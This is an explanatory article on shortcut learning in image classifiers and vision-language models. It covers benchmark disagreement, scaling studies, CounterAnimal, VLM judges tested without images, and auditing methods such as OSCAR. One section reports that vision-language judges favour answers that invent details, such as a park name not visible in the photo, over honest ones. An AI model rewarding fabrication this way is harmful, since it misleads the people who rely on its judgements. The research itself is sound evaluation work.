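Waterbirds and Citybirds rank the methods similarly partly because the same program pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Their agreement shows that changing the background hardly affects the ranking, but whether the ranking holds for photographs of birds in their actual surroundings would have to be tested on such photographs.

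Benchmarks also disagree because of the choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested four correction methods on four partly artificial datasets and found that how the images are divided into groups strongly affects how well each method works. Since K and worst-group accuracy both depend on these groups, a different division could change a benchmark's K and its ranking of methods.

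All these rankings also use worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that it can rise while precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, falls. On CelebA, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lower of the two classes' precision scores fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Two benchmarks could agree perfectly on worst-group accuracy and both fail to show this drop in precision. Bell and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to CelebA, whose labels sort people into two genders by appearance, and argue that nobody should use it as a benchmark.

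*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Its theory suggests that Waterbirds, CelebA and coloured MNIST favour methods that use group information because the spurious features in these datasets are simple and change strongly between training and test data. Subtler changes that involve many features at once may not meet the conditions under which such methods work. The paper's experiment on coloured digits also shows that how clearly a benchmark separates methods depends on the amount of training data. With 500 training images, accuracy on shifted test data ranged from 69.0% for ERM to 74.5% for the best correction method. With 2,000 images, it ranged only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

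*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied the same test of agreement to AI benchmarks more generally. It compared model rankings on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same capability usually agreed. Benchmarks for the same safety property agreed less, and correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were often close to zero or negative.

Comparisons of correction methods still use the contested datasets. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) proposes a new method and reports worst-group accuracy on NICO++ and ImageNetBG as well as Waterbirds and CelebA.

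## Are larger and more accurate models less prone to shortcuts?

A developer who distrusts the rankings of correction methods might use the largest or most accurate model available instead. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) supports this choice. It found that models with higher accuracy on an ordinary test usually do better on shifted images too, and that the relationship is often nearly linear.

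### Accuracy on the line

They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They tested each one on held-out images from its training source and on images from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. A gain of one point is harder near 100% than near 50%, so they first rescaled each accuracy p as

z = Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

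| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a new collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

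Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted images. On most of these datasets, a developer who raises ordinary accuracy can therefore expect higher accuracy on the shifted images.

One exception was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue samples in which models have to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital, so ordinary accuracy was almost useless for predicting which of them would work there. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

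Accuracy on the line also fits an earlier finding. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with images from several sources, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) did as well as the best published methods. If shortcuts were a serious problem on these datasets, methods designed to avoid them would probably have an advantage.

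### What the line can hide

Suppose 90% of the shifted photographs of cows and camels have the usual background, compared with 95% of those in the ordinary test. The table compares the background rule with two invented models that classify by the animal alone.

| Model | Ordinary test (95% match) | Shifted test (90% match) | Balanced test (50% match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker animal model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
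| Better animal model | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Background rule | 95% | 90% | 50% |

These models' ordinary and shifted scores rise together, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The model that relies entirely on a shortcut scores highest on both tests. Its shifted accuracy always equals the share of images in which the background matches the animal, so the shifted test can rank it below the better animal model only if that share drops below 88%.

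Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that in many popular benchmarks, the test images differ from the training images, but the spurious correlations do not change in a way that hurts models that use them. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably measure reliance on spurious correlations, and show that under these conditions ordinary and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do show such a correlation, so ERM's good results on them are weak evidence of whether avoiding shortcuts is worthwhile.

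*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) tested standard methods on three sets of coloured digits. Colour correlated with the label in the same direction in two sets and in the opposite direction in the third. The methods were accurate on the first two sets and did poorly on the third. Adding another set with the usual direction left a large gap in accuracy, but adding one with the reversed direction brought the worst accuracy much closer to the rest.

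However, a weak or negative correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to make accuracy on shifted data fall as ordinary accuracy rises. Shortcuts can contribute to this effect but are not required for it.

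Another, more optimistic reading of the straight lines is that real changes of place and time seldom reverse a shortcut, so relying on one does little harm in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, respond that averaging over all the shifted images can hide the harm. Suppose a more accurate model replaces an older one, and on a shifted test of 1,000 images, accuracy rises from 70% to 90% on 700 images but falls from 60% to 40% on the other 300. Overall accuracy still rises from 67% to 75%.

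Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method that searches standard benchmarks for groups of shifted test images on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test images tend to do worse. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted test images. A search for this pattern will find some images that fit it by chance, so the evidence is stronger when the selected images have something recognisable in common, as they report, and when the pattern also holds for models not used in the search.

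### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says the field tends to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested a similar assumption about shortcuts on 194 publicly available models from 16 families, including CLIP and SigLIP. The models had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets each contained between 13 million and 12.8 billion images with accompanying text.

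These models have two encoders, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors. To classify an image without any further training, one writes a description of each class and picks the class whose description is closest to the image:

label(x) = the class c that maximises cos(φ_I(x), φ_T(t_c))

In this formula for zero-shot classification, φ_I(x) is the vector for image x, φ_T(t_c) is the vector for the description of class c, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them.

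The study used ImageNet to measure general accuracy, CelebA to test one shortcut (gender, when predicting hair colour) and UrbanCars to test two (the background and a second object). The UrbanCars descriptions had the form "a photo of a {subtype} car", where the subtype was compact, sports or sedan for urban cars, and truck, jeep or pickup for country cars. They left out the words "urban" and "country", which would also have described the backgrounds. The CelebA descriptions mostly named hair colours, such as golden or auburn.

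None of the models were trained on UrbanCars for this test, so the 95% correlations in its training set did not affect them. Any association a model makes between trucks and forest roads must come from its original training images and text.

The measure for the two shortcut datasets was worst-group accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the models. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

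| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet and somewhat better on CelebA, but size was unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of it. One SigLIP model with 83.1% on ImageNet reached 86.4% on its worst UrbanCars group, while a CLIP model with 83.0% on ImageNet reached 31.2%.

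Sarridis and colleagues attribute the decline from left to right to the growing complexity of the shortcuts. With only two shortcut benchmarks, it is hard to separate the effect of complexity from the datasets' other differences. CelebA contains ordinary portraits, while UrbanCars contains cars and objects pasted onto backgrounds. A third dataset with one shortcut, or a version of UrbanCars with only the background shortcut, would test the explanation more directly.

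Their breakdown of the UrbanCars images comes closest to such a test. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the background and the object matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted with it, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. A conflicting background alone barely changed the correlation, while a conflicting object alone roughly halved it. The correlation was still slightly positive when both conflicted, which fits the view that larger models gain little on the hardest images, but not the view that they generally do worse.

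A model can also have low worst-group accuracy in a zero-shot test without using shortcuts. Suppose it labels 65% of country cars as urban, regardless of the background or second object. Its worst-group accuracy is then at most 35%, even though it uses neither shortcut. This could happen because the word "jeep" or "pickup" fits some of the photographs badly. When the study repeated the test with 80 other phrasings, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but shows that the wording affects the result.

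### What happens when only the size changes?

The largest models often have newer designs and better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues looked for models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of two to four such models and compared every smaller model with every larger one in the same set. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA's worst group and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars' worst group.

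The average for UrbanCars combines large increases and large decreases. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. The table shows four of the sets.

| Models | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIPA, trained on DataComp-1B | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| SigLIP2, trained on WebLI | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
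| CLIP, trained on MetaCLIP2 | 76.8%, 31.2% |

The comparisons are not independent either. The four CLIP models in the first row account for six of the 26 comparisons, and the second model's unusually low score affects three of those. The nine comparisons within the related SigLIP and SigLIP2 families average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. The results are therefore good evidence that a larger model can do much worse on UrbanCars, but weak evidence that increasing model size causes the loss.

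Other design choices had more consistent effects. Smaller patches let a vision transformer represent finer detail. In seven matched comparisons, widening the patches from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 6.8 points, and accuracy fell in six of the seven. On CelebA, the same change raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points. Higher image resolution added 3.4 points on UrbanCars and made almost no difference on CelebA.

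### More training data, or better training data?

The number of training images remained correlated with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.41). Averages for individual datasets suggest that most of this benefit comes at smaller dataset sizes. CommonPool is a collection of unfiltered web images released in four sizes.

| Images in CommonPool | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
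|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 3.8% | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| 128 million | 23.8% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| 1 billion | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

Models trained on 13 million images could hardly recognise anything, so shortcuts aren't needed to explain their low scores on UrbanCars. Between 1 billion and 12.8 billion images, accuracy kept rising on ImageNet and CelebA but not on UrbanCars. Models trained on LAION, another web collection, show a similar plateau, averaging 60.3% on UrbanCars with 400 million images and 62.2% with 2 billion. These averages cover different mixtures of architectures, so small differences between them mean little.

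Sarridis and colleagues attribute a gap of about 25 points on UrbanCars to curation alone, meaning the selection of better image-text pairs from a web collection. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers class as unfiltered.

Their tables don't support so strong a conclusion. The CommonCrawl average includes one large model that scored 26.8%, whereas two smaller ones trained on the same data scored 70.8% and 69.2%. DFNDR-2B also involves a processing step besides filtering. A cleaner comparison is between the largest version of CommonPool and DataComp-1B, which is a filtered subset of it. Models trained on the full pool averaged 74.7% on ImageNet, 82.1% on CelebA's worst group and 60.8% on UrbanCars. Those trained on the filtered set averaged 77.3%, 81.1% and 62.0%. Filtering made little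 difference to any of the three scores, although it left only about a tenth of the image-text pairs.

Curation may still help with two shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues compared seven sets of matched models that differed only in their training data, and found that curated and larger datasets tended to give better results. But the 25-point difference is between two favourable examples, so a developer should not expect filtering to produce a gain that large.

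### CounterAnimal and the shortcuts in CLIP's own training data

CLIP's reputation for robustness came from earlier tests, most of which used variants of ImageNet designed around the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of web images, which may contain different spurious correlations and may include some of the test images. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a test based on CLIP's own mistakes.

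They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a wildlife observation website, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and kept the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate formed the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate formed the hard group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

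The finished dataset, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones, covering 45 kinds of animal. The table shows how some of the models did when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. In the names of the vision transformers (ViT), the letters indicate size (B, L, H and bigG, from smallest to largest), and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
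|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to select the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, curated | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B, curated | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
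| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 |

A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet dropped 10.0 points, while a CLIP model with the same architecture trained on LAION-2B dropped 20.0. This reverses their ranking on the ImageNet variants. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model use different shortcuts, so a test designed around one kind's shortcuts will tend to make the other look robust.

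Some of the reversal follows from how the photographs were selected. The model used to select them has by far the largest drop, probably in part because some of its errors on the hard photographs were accidents that other models do not share. Other CLIP models may share more of its errors than ImageNet models do, whether or not backgrounds cause those errors. The ImageNet models in the full study also lost between 8 and 20 points. The drops for the best CLIP model in the table and the ConvNeXt with the same accuracy on easy photographs differ by only 1.3 points.

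Other researchers doubt that backgrounds explain the whole drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) repeated the test with OCCAM, a method meant to focus a model on the object. For two of the CLIP models, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6%, almost the same as without the method. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of CounterAnimal's difficulty to changes in viewpoint and size, and to confusion between similar species. For example, vultures photographed in the sky usually have their wings spread, while those in trees usually have them folded, so the two groups of photographs differ in more than the background.

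### Why matching images with text does not remove the shortcut

One might expect text to help, because a caption such as "a polar bear on grass" names the animal separately from its surroundings. Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified CLIP with linear encoders and two features. The true feature has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of σ, and the background has an average strength of μ and a standard deviation of s. The background agrees with the label with probability p. On images where the two disagree, the error is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), with

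κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²]

If σ is 1, s is 0.5, μ is 2 and p is 0.95, then κ is about −0.33 and the model gets at least 63% of the images whose background conflicts with the label wrong. The theorem applies only when the background is relatively strong and nearly always agrees with the label. It shows that training on text does not rule out shortcuts, but it does not establish how often a real CLIP model uses them.

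They also trained CLIP models further on images of objects whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. Neither kind of caption made the models noticeably more robust than ordinary training with labels.

### Why the two studies disagree about size and data

Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal, while more data of the same kind made little difference. Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite on UrbanCars. The two findings about data conflict less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues mainly compared datasets of 400 million images or more, and the average on UrbanCars also hardly changes in that range.

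The disagreement about size is more substantial, but it may depend on the kind of image. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models distinguish images of a class from images that merely contain something associated with it. Larger models consistently did better, as they did on CounterAnimal and, in the overall correlations, on CelebA. UrbanCars, the exception among these tests, has two shortcuts, but it is also the only one that consists entirely of artificial scenes.

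### Answering questions without the image

A newer type of vision-language model adds a language model to the image encoder and answers questions in words. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal with 20 possible answers. MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell 8.3 points from only 48.0% on the easy photographs, and LLaVA-1.5's fell 10.0 points from only 40.1%. Wang and colleagues describe these drops as smaller than CLIP's, but the CLIP figures printed beside them are identical to those from the 1,000-label test, so the comparison is unreliable.

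Models that answer questions about images can also take a shortcut through the wording of the question. If the wording makes one answer likely, a model can often be right without using the image. A simple test is to remove the image and measure how much accuracy falls.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, applied this test to models that judge other models' answers. The judge receives a question, an image and two answers, and must pick the answer people preferred. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks for this task, where guessing would score about 50%.

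| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without image | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 56.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 42.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | 48.8% | 46.3% |

The image never added more than about four points, and the more accurate judges did not depend on it more. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o gained one point from the image, while the much less accurate LLaVA-1.5 gained three. These are older models, and their successors may use images differently.

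Zou and colleagues traced the result to a preference for informative answers, those with more detail and explanation. In one example, the question is what a park is called, but the name cannot be read in the photograph. The judge chooses an answer that invents a name over one that correctly says the name is not visible. When asked the question directly, the same model answers that the image does not show the name.

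In about 68% of the cases on MLLM-as-a-Judge, people also preferred the more informative answer. A rule that always picked that answer would therefore score about 68% without seeing any image, slightly more than the best judge in the table. On a balanced set, the rule would score 50%, and the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. GPT-4o was 59 points more accurate when the more informative answer was right than when it was wrong. Together with its overall score, this gap implies accuracies of about 85% and 26%.

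Longer answers tend to be more informative, but length explained only part of the gap. After Zou and colleagues made the answers equally long, GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points. GPT-4o had also decided which answers counted as informative, which could exaggerate its gap, but the other judges had large gaps too. Accuracy improved by up to 9.8 points when a judge was asked to first correct both answers against the image and then compare them with the corrected version.

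### A benchmark that a text classifier can solve

A model's score without the images can also reveal a fault in a benchmark. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 images with a sarcastic caption, a literal caption and a mismatched one. The model has to classify each caption as sarcastic or not. Sarcastic and mismatched captions both conflict with the image, so detecting a conflict should not be enough to identify sarcasm.

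A classifier trained only on the benchmark's captions correctly labeled 99.6% of them as sarcastic or literal. The sarcastic captions came from an existing sarcasm dataset, while a language model wrote the literal ones, so the two probably differ in style. A model could therefore score well on the benchmark without comparing the caption with the image.

The four models in the study had not trained on these captions, and most did badly. InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics2-8B correctly rejected 96% to 99% of the mismatched captions but recognised only 8% to 14% of the sarcastic ones. They got both captions right for 7% to 13% of the images, compared with 71.5% for people and 25% for random guessing. These results look more like a bias towards answering "no" than a shortcut. Qwen's internal scores separated the two kinds of caption well, with an AUC of 0.90, but its threshold for answering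 "yes" was too high.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues describe a better safeguard, used in an earlier benchmark called NaturalBench. Each question is paired with two images that require opposite answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it cannot get both right.

### Shortcuts that need the image

Testing a model without the image cannot distinguish a shortcut that uses the image from the correct rule, which also uses it. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) constructs a simple case with coloured shapes on a grid. A question might ask how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one version of the dataset, red squares appear only to the left of the circle, so a model can count all the red squares and ignore the words "left of". In the other version, there are always red squares elsewhere, so this shortcut gives too high a number.

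For photographs, the equivalent is to vary the object and its usual surroundings separately. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a design for questions of the form "Is there a c in the image?". With boats and water as an example, it gives four sets of photographs:

| | Water present | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat present | Both object and surroundings support "yes" | Only the object supports "yes" |
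| No boat | Only the surroundings suggest "yes" | Neither suggests "yes" |

When a model answers "yes" to a question about whether a boat is present in an image of water without one, the surroundings probably caused the error. The researchers used their method to train LLaVA-1.6-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B to keep their correct answers on boats without water and to be less confident that a boat was present when an image showed only water. They report fewer invented objects and the same or better general performance in most tests. A language model proposed the surroundings to test and another program detected them in the images, so errors by either could put photographs in the wrong set.

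*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a much wider range of such associations, with a benchmark of 124 validated spurious patterns in realistic questions about images. It evaluates fifteen vision-language models, and even the most advanced of them, as of June 2025, often relied on the misleading cues.

The researchers also trained models on artificial examples of some patterns and tested them on others. The models improved on patterns they had not trained on, so they had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore, but their overall performance fell. The researchers suggest that models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts for part of their accuracy. Further training on a narrow set of artificial examples may instead have weakened unrelated skills. Training the same models on equally many artificial examples without misleading cues would help distinguish these explanations.

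## How can a shortcut be found when nobody has listed it?

DiagViB-6 varies six factors, UrbanCars two and Waterbirds one. A network could do well on all three benchmarks and still rely on a feature that none of them varies. Worst-group accuracy is similarly limited to features that someone has labelled, and Sarkar's analysis-of-variance audit to factors that the image generator can control. Some of the features that these methods leave out are invisible to people.

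### The camera as a shortcut

A digital photograph contains faint traces of how it was taken and saved. For example, JPEG compression discards fine detail, and camera settings affect blur and noise. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) that these traces influence which photographs a pretrained network treats as similar. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning in a follow-up, *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026). Photographers tend to use longer focal lengths for football than for plots of land, so traces of the focal length help predict the subject.

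The first of the team's two measurements tests whether a network encodes traces of the camera or compression setting. The team froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the network's internal features. If the classifier does better than guessing, the features contain information about the setting.

The second tests whether the trace affects predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test image by finding the stored images with the most similar features. Suppose the test image shows a beagle. In one arrangement, the stored beagles have the same JPEG setting as the test image and all other stored images have a different one. In the other arrangement, the stored beagles have the different setting and everything else matches. The distraction score is

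Δ = |accuracy in the first arrangement − accuracy in the second|

A network scores zero if its features ignore compression. In the camera test, the network must find a matching photograph taken with a different type of camera from the query. The wrong candidates were taken with either the same type of camera as the query or a different one.

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, before and after two remedies. One adds colour changes, greyscale and blur to the training images, and the other adds a linear layer that learns to hide the JPEG setting from a classifier. The guessing rates assume that all options are equally common.

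| Property | Options | Guessing | Recovered, before | Recovered, after | Δ before | Δ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 6 | 16.7% | 37.3% | 24.7% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Resizing | 3 | 33.3% | 63.4% | 46.9% | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Camera manufacturer | 9 | 11.1% | 23.8% | 18.9% | – | – |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% | 11.9% | 10.5% | – | – |
| Type of camera | 2 | – | – | – | 3.5 | 1.6 |

The standard network clearly encodes the JPEG setting, but reversing the pairing of compression and content changes accuracy by only 2.7 points. The two would rarely match so closely in an ordinary photo collection, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Together, the remedies lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%. The linear layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but on its own it also lowered Δ for resizing from 4.2 to 2.3 and for camera type from 3.5 to 2.3. This may be because all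 these traces lie in fine pixel detail. In UrbanCars, by contrast, correcting one shortcut strengthened the other.

To test the cause, Stojnić and colleagues planted correlations of different strengths between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes. They defined 22 settings, assigned one to each class and saved a chosen share of the class's images with it. The other images got random settings. When the share was zero, the linear classifier recovered the settings at close to chance. As the share grew, the network encoded the settings more strongly and Δ rose. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same planted correlation. The network had therefore learned to use compression to predict the class.

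Weak planted links between JPEG settings and classes caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and ImageNet's own link is weak. Its strength, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.047 in the usual ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks pretrained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces, but they were also trained on many more images and classes, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the planted links are.

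The team found a similar pattern for camera settings in LAION, where captions take the place of labels. They trained networks on three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The strongest association consistently produced more distraction, and the weakest tended to produce less. The linear classifier's results were less conclusive, so the amount of information about camera settings in the features did not simply match its effect on predictions.

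### Encoding a feature and using it

As Hermann and Lampinen found, a linear classifier can often recover a feature that the network does not use. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained one ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair on CelebA images in which hair colour almost always matched gender, and another on a roughly balanced set. A linear classifier could predict gender from the first network's features with an AUC of 0.982 and from the second's with an AUC of 0.972, yet the first network had far lower worst-group accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the AUCs would have judged the two networks almost equally likely to rely on gender.

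The reverse inference is safer because a network cannot use information that its features don't contain. However, a linear classifier's failure to find the information does not prove that it is absent, since the network may encode it nonlinearly.

### Comparing maps of the image

The same team's method, OSCAR, looks for signs of use in attribution maps (heatmaps of the regions that influenced a network's answer). It has four steps:

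1. Train two networks to compare with the one under audit. The reference network learns the same task from data balanced by a sensitive attribute, such as gender. The attribute network learns to predict that attribute.
2. Make a map for each network on every test image, divide it into blocks and rank the blocks by their average value.
3. Take each block's median rank over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
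4. Measure how closely the audited network's ranking follows the attribute network's, after removing what each shares with the reference network.

The last step matters because all three networks may concentrate on the face simply because the photographs show faces. With T for the audited network, A for the attribute network and R for the reference, the partial correlation is

ρ = (r(TA) − r(TR) · r(AR)) / √[(1 − r(TR)²)(1 − r(AR)²)]

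where each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If r(TA) is 0.8, r(TR) is 0.5 and r(AR) is 0.4, then ρ is about 0.76, so most of the similarity remains after the correction.

In the CelebA experiment, the audited network's 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 women without blond hair. The partial correlation was 0.96, and the map highlighted the lower part of the face, although the task concerned hair. As the team added more of these exceptions to the training data, worst-group accuracy rose, the correlation fell below zero and the map shifted towards the hair.

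Achara and colleagues then used the map to weaken the suspect regions in the trained network and strengthen the regions that mattered to the reference network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. It averaged only 21.1% when the same weights were shuffled to other positions, so the gain depended on location. On chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the attribute, the same correction raised worst-group accuracy only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with a second architecture it fell slightly. The signs of sex in an X-ray may be spread too widely for a map to isolate.

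OSCAR can find a visual cue that nobody has described, but the auditor must name the attribute and have labels for it. The method also requires a balanced reference network, which the developer could often use in place of the faulty one. OSCAR's test probably overstates significance because it shuffles the heatmap's blocks as if they were independent, although neighbouring blocks in a smooth heatmap have similar values.

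One map for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images, so Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, keep a separate pair of maps for each image. One map shows where the audited network agrees with the attribute network, and the other shows where it agrees with the reference. An algorithm then summarises all the pairs as eight recurring patterns, and an image can partly match several of them.

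### Searching for images that fail together

Failure-subset search starts from the network's errors instead of a suspected attribute. It looks for an error slice, a coherent set of images on which the network does much worse than usual. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs held-out images because a network may classify nearly all its training images correctly, leaving few errors to learn from.

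Many methods follow a procedure that *HiBug2* (2025) calls "slice-then-tag". They collect the errors, cluster them by similarity and have a person or a captioning program describe each cluster. In the earlier cow example, the background rule makes 50 errors on 1,000 test images, 25 of them cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. Good clustering would separate those two groups, and a person could then guess that the background is responsible.

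The description may still be wrong, because the captioning program has no information about how the audited network reached its answer. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. The method changes one concept at a time in each misclassified image and measures how much the prediction shifts. It keeps the most influential concepts, clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

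The explanation then comes from the model's own calculation. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovers known biases better than earlier methods do. But CB-SLICE works only on models of this type and can name only concepts on the model's list. If a bird model has concepts for wings and beaks but none for water, CB-SLICE can't name a water background as the cause.

Errors clustered in at least one of the eight patterns from the CelebA maps. A vision transformer misclassified about 13% of the balanced test images overall, but nine of the ten that best matched this pattern. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, which fits the shortage of blond men in the training data. Achara and colleagues displayed only the two patterns with the highest error rates, so some of this contrast comes from selection.

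Their held-out test is stronger evidence. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets, the riskiest fifth of the images contained well over a fifth of the errors. The ranking could save a human reviewer time, but unlike an ordinary failure-subset search, it needs a named attribute and the two extra networks. The study suggests using failure-subset search first to find candidate attributes and then making maps for each one.

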